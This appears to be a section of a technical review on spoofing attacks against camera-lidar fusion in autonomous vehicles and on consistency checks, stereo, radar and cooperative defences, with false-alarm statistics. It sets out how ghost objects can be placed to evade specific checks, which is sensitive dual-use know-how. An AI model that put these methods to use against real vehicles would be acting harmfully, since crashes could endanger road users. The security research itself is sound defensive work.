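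Hallyburton's team blames unrealistic assumptions in the original test. Hau's team took the boxes from KITTI's labels, whereas a vehicle has to use the less accurate boxes from its detector. An error in the box causes an error in the predicted shadow that grows with distance from the lidar. If the box of a car 7 m away is 30 cm too far to one side, the shadow is 86 cm off at 20 m and includes a strip of road that the lidar can observe. Hallyburton's team also objects that the original study tuned its settings on the test data and used only three patterns of false points.

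Distance explains some of the gap. Hau and colleagues placed their ghosts 5 to 8 m ahead and put the effective range at 10 m, while the frustum tests used cars at many distances. But the rebuilt Shadow-Catcher also did poorly on naive ghosts close to the vehicle, so distance can't explain the whole gap. Hallyburton's team rebuilt it from the published description without the source code, so software differences may also have contributed. The 94% is best read as the performance the method can reach with accurate boxes at short range. The re-test is closer to how a vehicle would use the method, but rejection rates of 64 to 97% are so high that an independent repeat would be useful.

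### The argument against LIFE

Hallyburton and colleagues did not run LIFE, but gave a reason why each of its three parts would miss the attack:

- The object matching projects the lidar data into the image, where the ghost and the real car overlap.
- The corresponding point method checks only a small set of distinctive image points, and the false points can lie where it has none.
- The sensor prediction also compares the data in the front view, which the attack leaves consistent.

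The first argument follows directly from the geometry. The second depends on the direction of LIFE's search, which starts from points in the image and looks for lidar points at the same distance. Most of the real car's lidar points are still there, so its image points have matches, and the software doesn't check whether each lidar cluster has a matching image point. A version that searched in the other direction might catch the ghost, because stereo would measure 25 m everywhere on the car and nothing at 32 m. The third argument is harder to judge without a test, since a prediction network might detect that some distances had changed.

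Liu and Park acknowledged that when most false points are behind or very near real objects, "the induced fake objects cannot be detected". The attack's project page, Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, lists CARLO, SVF and Shadow-Catcher as defeated and LIFE as probably defeated.

### From one scan to a false path

Because trackers usually discard a ghost that lasts only one scan, Hallyburton's team also tested sequences, using a tracker with a chi-squared gate. In the first scene, a car stood 35 m away across a junction. Over two seconds, the attacker injected ten clusters of 65 points behind the car, placed to make it seem to accelerate towards the vehicle. The model detected eight of the clusters, and the gate accepted all eight. The resulting track predicted a collision in just over a second.

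In the second scene, the vehicle was following a car at 25 m/s and already had a precise track of it. Five injections over one second made the car seem to pull away. Adaptive cruise control would respond by speeding up, although the real gap had not changed.

These are two hand-picked scenes, so eight out of ten is not a general success rate. The tracker also followed only one object in each frustum, to match Frustum PointNet. A tracker that followed the real car and the ghost separately might have kept following the real car. Still, the scenes show that the gate offers little protection when the attacker moves the ghost gradually.

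The physical evidence is more limited. The team used the old VLP-16 lidar and put the spoofer behind a real car, with a clear view over its roof. They moved a cluster of false points steadily away from the car and back. The spoofer and the lidar stayed still, although the car between them moved in some runs. The attack would endanger people only if the victim's vehicle were moving, and the spoofer would then have to follow it.

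The 2025 road tests by Sato and colleagues showed that aiming at a moving vehicle is no longer the main obstacle. But the attack in those tests hid a pedestrian, whereas a frustum attack has to place false points at a chosen distance. If the lidar randomises its timing, the false points would still lie in line with the real car but would not form a compact cluster behind it.

Miroslav Pajic, who led the research, saw little risk of people setting up lasers to trick individual cars on the motorway. Pajic was more concerned about military vehicles, and about hackers who might create the false points without a laser and so affect many vehicles at once (Duke Pratt School of Engineering, *WARNING*, 2022).

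### Deceiving both sensors together

The frustum attack relies on a real car in the camera image, but an attacker who can also deceive the camera doesn't need one. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated an attack that combines an infrared projection, which the camera records as a person or a car, with false lidar points at the matching position.

The researchers altered 400 KITTI scenes, pasting a picture of an object into each image and adding lidar points from a real object 20 to 40 m ahead. They used the calibration matrices to line the two up. An attack succeeded if the detector reported the right kind of object in roughly the right place with a confidence above 0.5. This happened in 176 of the 200 scenes with a car and 166 of the 200 with a pedestrian, for a total of 342 scenes (85.5%).

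That rate overstates how convincing the pedestrians are. The successful ones had a median confidence of 0.56, compared with 0.79 for the cars. Half of the successful pedestrians only just exceeded the threshold, and a vehicle that required 0.6 would have ignored most of them.

Khan and Hasan conclude that agreement between the sensors can deceive fusion. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of agreement, because they report no scenes in which they altered only the lidar or only the image. They describe the target as a fusion system that is built around PointPillars and attaches image features to the lidar points. PointPillars was designed as a lidar detector, and in tests by You and colleagues, ghost cars in lidar data alone nearly always fooled it. Those ghosts were much closer, and the dataset was different, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Even so,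 the pasted pictures may have contributed little to the 85.5%.

The study also includes no consistency check. A check that matches camera and lidar boxes would presumably have passed these phantoms, since the attack was designed to align the two. An occlusion check might have caught them, because Khan and Hasan describe the altered point cloud as the real points plus the false ones, which would leave visible the road that a solid object would hide.

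Khan and Hasan carried out the attack only by altering sensor data, and a physical version would be much harder. The attacker would have to estimate how the lidar and camera are aligned, then deliver the fake image and the fake lidar points within the same fusion cycle, about 100 ms for KITTI's lidar. A pedestrian 60 cm wide spans 23 pixels at 30 m, so an aiming error of one degree, or about 20 pixels, would leave the image and the points barely overlapping. The attacker would also have to keep correcting the aim as the vehicle moved, perhaps in sunlight that washes out the projected image. Khan and Hasan acknowledge these difficulties and leave the hardware for future work.

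A single object can also deceive both sensors. In *Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), a camera detector and a camera-lidar fusion model both missed computer-generated pedestrians inserted into nuScenes scenes.

### Measuring the distance a second way

The frustum attack relies on the lidar being the only source of distance, so the most direct remedy is to add a second source. With stereo cameras 50 cm apart and the same focal length as before, the real car at 25 m would shift by 22.8 pixels between the two images. An object at 32 m would shift by 17.8 pixels, and the five-pixel difference is easy to measure.

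The remedy works less well at longer distances. If the check tolerates three pixels of error, an attacker could make a car 25 m away seem about 4 m farther off, and a car 60 m away seem about 28 m farther off. Hallyburton told Duke's Pratt School of Engineering that protecting the whole vehicle would also take several pairs of cameras.

Stereo cameras should also help against a projected phantom. If the attacker projects the image onto the road, the stereo pair measures the distance to the road surface. If the attacker shines it into the lenses, they need a separate version for each camera, shifted by the right number of pixels.

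A cheaper option is to estimate distance from a single image, using the object's apparent size and its surroundings. The car in the example is 68 pixels tall. If it were 32 m away, it would have to be 1.9 m tall and 2.3 m wide, which is large for a car but not for a van. Size alone therefore reveals large shifts in distance better than small ones.

*What Would Trojans Do?*, from Hallyburton's group, tested this option against an attacker who has tampered with the lidar itself and can rewrite its distance readings. It first describes a monitor that looks for disagreement over time. A tracker normally keeps a score for each object, which goes up when a detection fits and changes by

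$$\Delta L = \ln(1 - P_D)$$

when a sensor misses the object, where $P_D$ is the probability that the sensor detects a real one. If the camera normally detects 90% of cars, each miss costs 2.3. Suppose each fitting lidar detection adds 3. The combined score then rises by 0.7 per frame, and the tracker eventually confirms a ghost that the camera has never detected. The monitor keeps a separate score for each sensor. After ten frames, the lidar's score is 30 and the camera's is −23, and the gap triggers an alarm.

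This monitor cut the success rate to under 20% for attacks that add false objects. But it can miss a frustum attack, because the camera keeps detecting the real car and the software counts those detections as evidence for the false object, so both scores rise together.

A check for agreement between lidar and camera can miss an attack that requires no knowledge of the scene. The attacker records a few seconds of lidar data and plays it backwards. On a fairly straight road, a car's path covers much the same part of the image in either direction, so the bounding boxes from the replayed lidar data still overlap the camera's boxes.

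The second defence tracks objects separately in the lidar data and in the 3D positions estimated from the images, and compares the tracks. This comparison shows that the ghost and the real car are at different distances, even though they share the same pixels. In tests of five lidar attacks on 36 KITTI scenes and 135 nuScenes scenes, safety-critical incidents fell below 5% for every attack.

When the two sensors disagree about an object, the design can't distinguish a false object added to one sensor's data from a real one removed from it, so it treats the object as false and deletes it. A translation attack does both. Deletion stops the vehicle from braking for the false object but doesn't restore the real car, which the vehicle may not detect. The design also missed somewhat more real objects than the other designs when there was no attack. Keeping the camera's detection as a possible obstacle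 would be safer than deleting both tracks.

Radar could supply the distance too, and its speed measurement would be especially useful in the adaptive cruise scene. The lidar track shows the car ahead pulling away, while the radar echo from the same car shows no change in speed. The attacker would have to falsify the radar as well, which is harder but not impossible. Khan, Islam and Hasan cite work by Zhu and colleagues on objects that interfere with lidar, camera and radar at the same time.

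There is little evidence on how well these remedies would work against an adaptive attacker. The attacks in *What Would Trojans Do?* followed fixed recipes and did not try to fool the distance estimate. An attacker who knew about the estimate could keep the shift within its normal error, or put a pattern on the real car that makes it look farther away. Liu and Park tested LIFE only against naive spoofing. Yang and colleagues ran the best adaptive test of stereo, and their odd-one-out network usually identified the altered input. But their attacker made small changes to every pixel of one input rather than placing a compact ghost behind a real car.

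### Looking from somewhere else

A ghost lines up with a real car only from the victim's position. From the side, the space behind the real car is visibly empty, so another vehicle or a roadside sensor could expose the attack. Pajic suggested that nearby cars share some of their data, since an attacker with a laser is unlikely to fool many of them at once. A cyberattack might fool many, but Pajic expected differences between brands to limit it.

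The second viewpoint has to be well placed. Suppose another car drives level with the victim in the next lane, 3.5 m to the side. The real car is 4.5 m long, with its rear 25 m ahead, and the ghost's rear is 32 m ahead. Seen from the next lane, the real car still hides all but about an eighth of the ghost's width. A sensor across a junction or in an oncoming car would have a much clearer view.

The vehicles also need to know what each of them can see. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) explains that without an accurate estimate of each sensor's field of view, the software may treat a real object as an attack because it is hidden from one vehicle. If the software underestimates what the other vehicles can see, an attacker could place a fake object in an area it wrongly treats as hidden from them.

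*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) proposes a system that estimates how far to trust each participant. It compares each participant's reports with the others', updates its trust estimates after every comparison and gives less weight to participants with low trust. In a simplified version, suppose the system gives a 90% probability that a roadside lidar is uncompromised, and that a contradiction is four times as likely from a compromised sensor as from an uncompromised one. One contradiction lowers that probability to 69%, and a second lowers it to 36%. The real system uses whole probability distributions instead of single values, and Hallyburton and Pajic tested it under attack in the CARLA simulator.

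This kind of defence relies on the attacker being unable to make enough participants give the same false report, which isn't guaranteed. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023) notes that one adversarial object may compromise more than one lidar. Sharing data also creates a new way to attack, since a participant can send false reports. An adaptive attacker could behave honestly until the other participants trusted it, then report an object that isn't there.

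### Making one deception satisfy every check

Adding more checks helps only if they miss different attacks. The frustum attack gets past box matching, CARLO and SVF because all three depend on what lies in a given direction. Running them together would therefore stop few more fake objects behind real cars than running one.

A better combination uses checks that restrict the attacker in different ways. For the real car at 25 m, box matching confines the ghost to between 18 and 35 m. CARLO should reject most ghosts in front of the car, unless the attacker can replace nearly every pulse that crosses them. Stereo with a tolerance of three pixels rules out ghosts more than about 4 m behind the car. The attacker is left with a small shift, which is unlikely to cause a crash by itself. But when the real car is at 60 m, the same combination still allows a ghost up to about 25 m behind it.

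The coordinated phantom passes box matching, but the attacker would also need to produce a radar echo, an empty lidar shadow and the right shift between stereo images, all at the same position and moving together. Each is a separate engineering problem, and an error in any one could reveal the attack.

These are geometric estimates. There seems to be no published test of such a combination against an attacker who knows all of its parts. The closest is Yu and colleagues' test of PhySense, in which a small share of adaptive patterns evaded several kinds of evidence at once. That attacker targeted only the camera and wanted to change a label, so the result may not apply to false distances.

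Letting any one of several checks raise the alarm also increases false alarms. If three independent checks each flag 5% of real objects, together they flag about 14%. Requiring at least two checks to flag an object reduces this to about 0.7%. But if the three are box matching, CARLO and stereo, a ghost behind a real car passes the first two, so only stereo flags it, which is not enough to raise the alarm.

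## How many false alarms does ordinary driving produce?

A consistency check runs almost entirely on drives without an attacker, so its practical value depends on how often sensors disagree when they are not under attack. In one large count from October 2026, 45% of the real objects found by a camera or lidar detector were found by only one of the two. Some of these disagreements last for a single scan, but others last for seconds and are much harder to filter out.

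### Small, distant and dark objects

Camera and lidar lose detail at different rates as an object gets farther away. In the example camera from earlier sections, a traffic cone 70 cm tall and 30 cm wide covers about 27 by 11 pixels at 30 m. KITTI's scanner puts about three rows of points on it. The camera detector may recognise the cone by its stripes while the lidar detector can't tell it from a post. At 60 m, a truck's large rear still returns lidar points, but the camera detector often has trouble estimating how far away the truck is.

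Darkness can also make the camera and lidar disagree. A pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road may barely show in the camera image, whereas lidar supplies its own light. But very dark surfaces reflect less of the laser pulse, so a black car can return fewer points than a white one at the same distance.

### Reflections, spray and glare

A glass shopfront creates lidar ghosts the same way an attacker's mirror does. In *Ghost-FWL*, Ikeda, Hara and colleagues (2026) recorded pedestrians near glass-walled buildings and ran a detector trained on KITTI on the recordings. The detector labelled 68 to 76% of the ghost reflections as pedestrians, depending on how the lidar selected its echoes. A filter that examines the complete record of each returning pulse reduced this to 1.34%.

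The test used only 102 frames, all from places with glass, so it doesn't give the rate for an average street. Commercial lidars typically don't output the record that the filter needs. The problem may be growing, because more sensitive lidars have a longer range and also pick up weaker indirect reflections.

Many more surfaces act as mirrors for radar, because its waves are about 4 mm long and walls, parked cars and guard rails are smooth enough to reflect them. The resulting indirect echoes, called multipath, produce ghost points, which are detections where there is no object. In *The Radar Ghost Dataset*, Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues (2021) labelled about 100,000 ghost points and 600,000 points from real objects in 71 minutes of recordings. They parked the vehicle near reflective surfaces and had a pedestrian or cyclist move past, so their ratio of one ghost point to six real ones is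 probably higher than in ordinary traffic.

A few stray points do little harm, but *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025) warns that multipath in some urban areas can form clusters large enough to look like objects, and may be more common there than in nuScenes. The clusters also follow the geometry of the scene. *Ghost Points Matter* (2025) describes a radar method that uses this in tunnels, tracing ghost points back along their reflections to locate vehicles hidden by other traffic. This regularity is a disadvantage for a consistency check. For example, a pedestrian walking beside a flat wall has a mirror image that moves along behind the wall, and a tracker can accept it as a real object for as long as the pedestrian stays there.

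Software can remove many of these ghosts if it models the reflections. In one scenario in *Multipath Extended Target Tracking with Labeled Random Finite Sets* (2026), a tracker that ignored reflections produced 9,129 false positives, compared with 872 for a version that modeled them. Both made between 17,000 and 18,500 correct detections.

Spray can disturb the camera and the lidar at the same time. For *SemanticSpray++* (2024), Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues labelled recordings from a wet airstrip, where a test vehicle followed a car or van 20 to 30 m ahead at 50 to 130 km/h. Wipers crossed the camera's view, spray blurred it, and sunlight off the wet surface overexposed parts of the image. The vehicle ahead sometimes disappeared from the image completely, so the team had to estimate its position from earlier and later frames. The lidar received fewer points from that vehicle and extra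 points from the spray, and the detectors reported some of the spray as objects.

PointPillars, trained on nuScenes, had an average precision of 12.8% for the van. After further training on spray-free scans from the same test vehicle, its average precision rose to 72.3% on the wet recordings. Much of the original error therefore came from unfamiliar conditions, such as where the sensors were mounted, rather than the weather.

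Other faults can last for a whole drive. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, modelled 16 types of camera fault, including raindrops on the lens, dirt inside the camera and damage from flying gravel. They also modelled lidar faults, such as a strong light that overwhelms part of the detector. In simulation, some of these faults made Baidu's Apollo drive unsafely, and the team reproduced more than 60% of those failures with a real vehicle. An alarm caused by such a fault is a false report of an attack, but the vehicle still needs to detect the fault.

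### Drifting calibration and late images

Vibration and temperature changes can move a sensor slightly after the vehicle leaves the factory. A very small movement does little harm. *MODISSA* (2021), which describes a research vehicle, reports that a 0.1-degree error has an effect of 17 cm at 100 m. With the example camera and a matching threshold of 0.5, a one-degree error would leave every car beyond about 34 m and every pedestrian beyond about 11 m without a match. All of these objects would trigger the check together and keep triggering it until someone corrected the calibration.

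Software that tries to correct the calibration during a drive may make the error worse. Ma and Yan (2026), in *Auditing Targetless Camera–LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use*, tested a method that lines up edges in the lidar data with edges in the image. They added known calibration errors to 27 recordings from Argoverse 2, another driving dataset. When the rotation error averaged 1.25 degrees, the method increased it to 6.24 degrees, because foliage, shadows and road texture also create edges in the image. Using 20 frames together reduced larger rotation errors by 2.5 degrees but increased the position error by 18 cm. Other methods may do better, but designers shouldn't assume that recalibration has removed the cause of a vehicle's alarms.

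Timing errors affect moving objects most. Suppose the lidar measures a motorcycle crossing the road at 50 km/h, and the camera takes its image 50 ms later. In that time the motorcycle moves 0.69 m. If it is 2.2 m long and both detectors draw perfect boxes, the overlap is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\ell - v\,\Delta t}{\ell + v\,\Delta t} = \frac{2.2 - 0.69}{2.2 + 0.69} = 0.52$$

where $\ell$ is the motorcycle's length, $v$ its speed and $\Delta t$ the delay. The distance to the motorcycle doesn't matter, because it changes the size of the box and the size of the shift by the same factor. At a threshold of 0.5, the boxes only just match.

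With a delay of 10 ms, about the gap that Ma and Yan corrected for in Argoverse 2, the overlap would be 0.88. With a delay of 100 ms, it would be 0.23, and the check would flag both boxes. Some fusion software allows delays that long. In the attack tests from *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), the software paired camera and lidar data up to 100 ms apart during normal operation.

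Synchronising the clocks doesn't solve this completely, because a spinning lidar measures different directions at different moments. In *CATS-V2V*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) synchronised their sensors to within a millisecond, then compared hand-drawn boxes in the images with labelled 3D boxes projected from the lidar data. When they paired each scan with the image closest to its timestamp, 39% of objects had an overlap of at least 0.5. When they instead used the time the lidar measured each object, the share rose to 59%.

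Even with the better method, a check with an overlap threshold of 0.5 would have flagged 41% of the objects, without any detector errors or bad weather to blame. This result comes from a single clip. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would also help, reducing the share flagged to 31%.

The right delay can differ between cameras on the same system. *Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System* (2026) reports tests of three delays for each of three roadside cameras. The best delay was 30 ms for one camera, 50 ms for another and 65 ms for the third.

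### How often camera and lidar detectors disagree

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured the combined effect of many of these causes. They ran a camera detector (StreamPETR) and a lidar detector (TransFusion-L) on the part of nuScenes set aside for testing, and recorded which detectors found each of 187,544 labelled objects. A detection counted if its confidence was at least 0.3 and its box, seen from above, had an intersection over union above 0.3 with the true box.

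Both detectors found 37.8% of the objects. The camera detector alone found 8.6%, the lidar detector alone found 22.4%, and neither found 31.2%. An object that both detectors miss can't cause a disagreement, so the relevant share is

$$\frac{8.6 + 22.4}{37.8 + 8.6 + 22.4} = \frac{31.0}{68.8} = 45\%$$

The last column of the table gives the same calculation for each class and distance:

| | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Disagreement among found objects |
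|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% | 45% |
| Car | 52.1% | 5.3% | 19.6% | 23.0% | 32% |
| Truck | 46.5% | 2.9% | 24.2% | 26.4% | 37% |
| Traffic cone | 30.2% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 38.7% | 51% |
| Pedestrian | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% | 55% |
| Bicycle | 21.3% | 14.2% | 18.5% | 46.0% | 61% |
| 0–10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 25% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% | 42% |
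| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% | 53% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% | 54% |

The data covers 6,019 frames with an average of about 31 objects each, of which nearly ten were found by only one detector. A check that flagged every unmatched object would therefore raise about ten flags per frame. Restricting the check to objects within 10 m would help, but a quarter of the objects detected in that range would still lack a match.

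The detectors tend to miss the same objects. Of all objects, 31% are found by exactly one detector, compared with the 51% expected if their misses were independent. These shared misses reduce false alarms, but a real object that both detectors miss doesn't trigger the check.

The gap between the camera and lidar detectors also varied with direction. On average, the camera detector's share of objects found was 7 percentage points lower than the lidar detector's in front of the vehicle and 20 points lower behind it. Cao and colleagues suggest that this is because the rear camera's wider lens spreads the same number of pixels over a larger area.

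These figures depend on the detectors. The share of pedestrians that only the camera detector found was 13.7% with StreamPETR but 6.4% with an older and much weaker camera detector, because StreamPETR found more of the pedestrians that the lidar detector missed. Improving one sensor's software can therefore increase this kind of disagreement, although it also increases the total number of objects that both detectors find.

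The overlap rule also matters, especially for small objects. If a detector places a pedestrian 60 cm wide just 33 cm too far away, the overlap falls below 0.3 and the pedestrian counts as missed. For a car 4.5 m long, the same rule allows an error of 2.4 m. Some of the camera detector's misses are probably pedestrians it detected but placed at slightly wrong distances. A check that matches boxes in the image would ignore such errors and might find fewer disagreements, but it would also miss the frustum attack because it ignores distance.

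On the other hand, the count leaves out ghost detections, a major source of disagreement, because it starts from real objects and records which ones the detectors missed. If a reflection or a patch of spray makes the lidar detector report a car that isn't there, the 45% doesn't include that error. The study also doesn't break its results down by weather or lighting.

Some of the disagreement is predictable. When a car was within 30 m and had at least 50 lidar points, both detectors found it 89% of the time. When a cone or pedestrian had fewer than five points, the camera detector alone found it 54 to 67% of the time. A check could give more weight to a missed detection when both sensors normally detect that kind of object under those conditions. Cao and colleagues used such patterns to improve fusion but did not test whether they help detect attacks. An attacker who knew the patterns could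 imitate an object that one sensor often misses.

### Ten false alarms a second

Even a check that handles most of this can produce many false alarms. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of objects each time it tests them. A vehicle that tracks 20 objects and tests each one ten times a second runs 200 tests a second, so it would raise ten false alarms a second.

To reduce false alarms, detectors usually wait for several flags in a row. If errors are independent, the chance of five consecutive flags on one object is $0.05^5$, or about 3 in 10 million. At 200 tests a second, that is one false alarm every 4.4 hours. Waiting for five flags delays detection by about half a second.

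But a wet lens or a reflection doesn't disappear after a tenth of a second. Suppose the overall rate is still 5%, but each flag has an 80% chance of leading to another in the next test. Two of the ten flags a second then start a new series, and $0.8^4 = 41\%$ of those series reach the five flags that trigger an alarm. The vehicle gets 0.8 false alarms a second, about 13,000 times as many as with independent errors.

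For an alarm that makes the vehicle brake, even one every 4.4 hours would be far too many. A stricter target might be one false alarm in 10,000 hours, which is 27 years for someone who drives an hour a day. In that time the check runs 7.2 billion tests, so without a waiting rule the false alarm rate must be

$$\frac{1}{200 \times 3{,}600 \times 10{,}000} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-10}$$

per test, or about 1.4 in 10 billion. On paper, a check with a 1% error rate and a rule of five consecutive flags meets this target, because $0.01^5$ is 1 in 10 billion. With the persistent errors described above, the same check would raise a false alarm about every six seconds. Reducing the error rate of each test therefore achieves little unless the designer also removes the lasting causes of disagreement.

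Another option is to monitor how often a check raises flags over a longer period. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes simulations of tests set to flag 5% or 20% of time steps. One test set to 20% flagged 18% of steps without an attack and 99% during an attack it was designed to detect. That difference is large enough to notice the attack despite a 20% false alarm rate. The simulations calculated alarm rates over the previous 100 time steps, or ten seconds at ten tests a second. That is too slow for emergency braking but could reveal a long-running attack. A dirty lens could also raise the rate.

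### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

Even a rare false alarm can be much more common than an attack. Let $\pi$ be the probability of an attack in a given hour, $D$ the probability that the check detects it, and $F$ the probability of a false alarm in an hour without one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm comes from an attack is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{D\,\pi}{D\,\pi + F\,(1-\pi)}$$

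Suppose there is one attack per million hours of driving, an invented figure, and the check detects 99% of attacks. If the check meets the strict target of one false alarm in 10,000 hours, a million hours will produce about one true alarm and 100 false ones, so about 1% of alarms will come from an attack. With one false alarm every 4.4 hours, about one alarm in 230,000 would come from an attack.

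Better detection hardly changes this. Raising $D$ from 99% to 100% adds one true alarm in 100 million hours, when there would also be 10,000 false ones. Half of all alarms would be genuine only if false alarms were as rare as attacks.

The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on where the vehicle drives. If a military vehicle in hostile territory faced one attack in 100 hours, 99% of the alarms from the same check would be genuine. A design that ignores most alarms may make sense for a family car but may be dangerous for the military vehicle.

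Bayes' rule also explains why repeated flags add little evidence of an attack when one persistent error could cause them all. If a test detects 99% of attacks and has a 5% false alarm rate, one flag multiplies the odds of an attack by $0.99/0.05 \approx 20$, and five independent flags multiply them by about 3 million. But if a false alarm has an 80% chance of repeating on the next scan, each further flag multiplies the odds by only $0.99/0.8 \approx 1.2$, and all five together multiply them by about 46. Evidence from a different source, such as radar, would usually add more than another scan from the same two sensors.

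### Why published rates are hard to compare

Two checks with a 5% false alarm rate can differ enormously in how often they would interrupt a drive. PercepGuard's 5% is per track, while other studies count objects in a single scan, or whole frames. The table converts some of the rates given earlier into alarms on the same imaginary drive. It assumes 20 objects in view, each visible for 20 seconds, with ten scans a second and independent errors:

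| Check | Reported false alarm rate | Unit | False alarms on the imaginary drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow-Catcher (original test) | 6.9% | Object in one scan | 14 a second |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7% | Frame | 2 a second |
| ADoPT (dense test) | 4.5% | Frame | 1 every 2 seconds |
| PercepGuard (boxes only) | 5% | Track | 3 a minute |

The conversion is rough, because real errors persist from scan to scan and each study used different data. It also favors Shadow-Catcher, which rejected far more real objects in the independent re-test. Still, the unit matters a great deal. A 5% rate per object and scan would produce 200 times as many alarms as PercepGuard's 5% per track, because each object is in view for 200 scans. PhySense's rate of about 5% is more comparable to PercepGuard's, because Yu and colleagues followed each object through a short video.

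Some studies use measures that can't be converted, such as AION's AUROC or the number of lidar points that MirrorGuard wrongly removed. A graph of detection rate against false alarm rate is more useful, because a carmaker can see what share of attacks the detector catches at the false alarm rate it would accept. *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) includes these graphs for a detector of optical attacks. In five of seven attack scenarios, the detector caught every attack at all the false alarm rates shown. In the other two, it caught more than 99.5% with a false alarm rate below 5%. But even a graph can't show that a detector achieves a rate of one in 10 billion unless the test contained billions of benign samples.

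No study described so far reported false alarms per hour over a long benign drive. Hallyburton and colleagues acknowledge that KITTI, which they and many others used, is small and may not represent everyday driving. Yu's team made the longest recordings, 8.6 hours from a Tesla's cameras.

Such recordings can prove little about the false-alarm rate. If a check raises no alarms in $T$ hours, the true rate could still be as high as $3/T$ per hour, with 95% confidence. All 1,000 nuScenes scenes together last about 5.6 hours, so a check that raised no false alarms on them could still raise one every 1.9 hours. For 8.6 hours, the limit is one every 2.9 hours. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 hours would take 30,000 hours without an alarm.

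That is far more than a university team can record with one car, but a manufacturer could do it. If 1,000 customers' cars ran the check for an hour a day, without letting it affect the driving, they would cover 30,000 hours in a month. The recordings would also include the effects of rain, glass and ageing sensor mounts, which short datasets mostly leave out.

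## How do production cars use radar to confirm what the camera sees?

Carmakers already use one kind of cross-modal check on public roads. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when a crash is imminent, and many versions first compare a forward radar with a camera. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), carmakers now fit AEB to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) sold in the United States. A false alarm can make a car brake hard in traffic, so designers have had to decide how much agreement between the sensors to require.

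### Both sensors or either one

An AND rule brakes only if camera and radar both report an obstacle. An OR rule brakes if either of them does. Suppose the camera software misses 4% of real obstacles and the radar software misses 10%. In harmless scenes, such as a metal plate or a shadow on the road, the camera software wrongly reports an obstacle 1% of the time and the radar software 5%. These rates are invented. If the errors are independent, the AND rule gives

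$$\text{missed} = 1 - 0.96 \times 0.90 = 13.6\%, \qquad \text{false} = 0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.05\%$$

and the OR rule gives

$$\text{missed} = 0.04 \times 0.10 = 0.4\%, \qquad \text{false} = 1 - 0.99 \times 0.95 = 5.95\%$$

Real errors tend to coincide, because a small or half-hidden object is hard for any sensor. If two errors have probabilities $p$ and $q$ and a correlation $\rho$, the probability of both is

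$$pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 real obstacles and 10,000 harmless scenes:

| | Missed, independent | Missed, $\rho = 0.3$ | False, independent | False, $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Radar alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| AND | 1,360 | 1,184 | 5 | 70 |
| OR | 40 | 216 | 595 | 530 |

When errors are correlated, the AND rule still prevents most false braking, but it allows 14 times as much as the calculation for independent errors predicts. The OR rule misses five times as many obstacles as predicted. A correlation of 0.3 is not extreme, since the October 2026 count of nuScenes objects by Cao and colleagues implies a correlation of about 0.4 between camera and lidar detectors' misses, although radar may differ.

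Software can also weigh the evidence from each sensor. It divides the probability of a sensor's output if there is an obstacle by the probability of that output if there isn't, then multiplies the sensors' ratios together. With the rates above, a camera report gives a ratio of $0.96/0.01 = 96$ and a radar report gives $0.90/0.05 = 18$. If the camera reports an obstacle and the radar doesn't, the product is $96 \times 0.10/0.95 \approx 10$, which moderately favours an obstacle. If only the radar reports one, the product is about 0.7, which is slight evidence against an obstacle. If both do, it is about 1,700. A designer could use a warning or light braking when only the camera reports an obstacle, and keep full braking for when both do.

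The rule also determines what an attacker has to do. Under AND, an attacker can hide an obstacle by deceiving either sensor, but has to deceive both to make the car brake for a fake one. Under OR, deceiving one sensor is enough to cause braking, but hiding an obstacle requires deceiving both. The Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian in 2020, with nothing solid for its radar to detect, behaved as if it followed a rule closer to OR.

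### Why radar software discounts stationary objects

Radar measures how fast the vehicle is closing on an object. If the object is almost straight ahead, subtracting this closing speed from the vehicle's own speed gives the object's speed over the ground. A vehicle travelling at 100 km/h closes at 20 km/h on a car doing 80 km/h, and at 100 km/h on a stopped car, a bridge, an overhead sign or a manhole cover.

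Position doesn't separate stopped cars from bridges well either. Many older automotive radars did not measure height, and they could distinguish objects side by side only if they were several degrees apart. A bridge whose underside is 4.5 m higher than the radar is only 2.6 degrees above the horizontal at a distance of 100 m. A car that braked for every strong stationary echo would keep braking for bridges. Designers therefore made the software discard stationary echoes or give them little weight, usually with an exception for objects that it had already tracked while they were moving. The software keeps tracking a car that brakes to a halt ahead, but it may never track one that had stopped before the radar first detected it.

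This can be dangerous when the car in front changes lanes and reveals a stopped vehicle. In January 2018, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot hit a stationary fire engine in Culver City, California, just after the car ahead changed lanes. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the emergency braking did not activate. It attributed the crash mainly to the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, so it is unclear how much the treatment of stationary echoes contributed.

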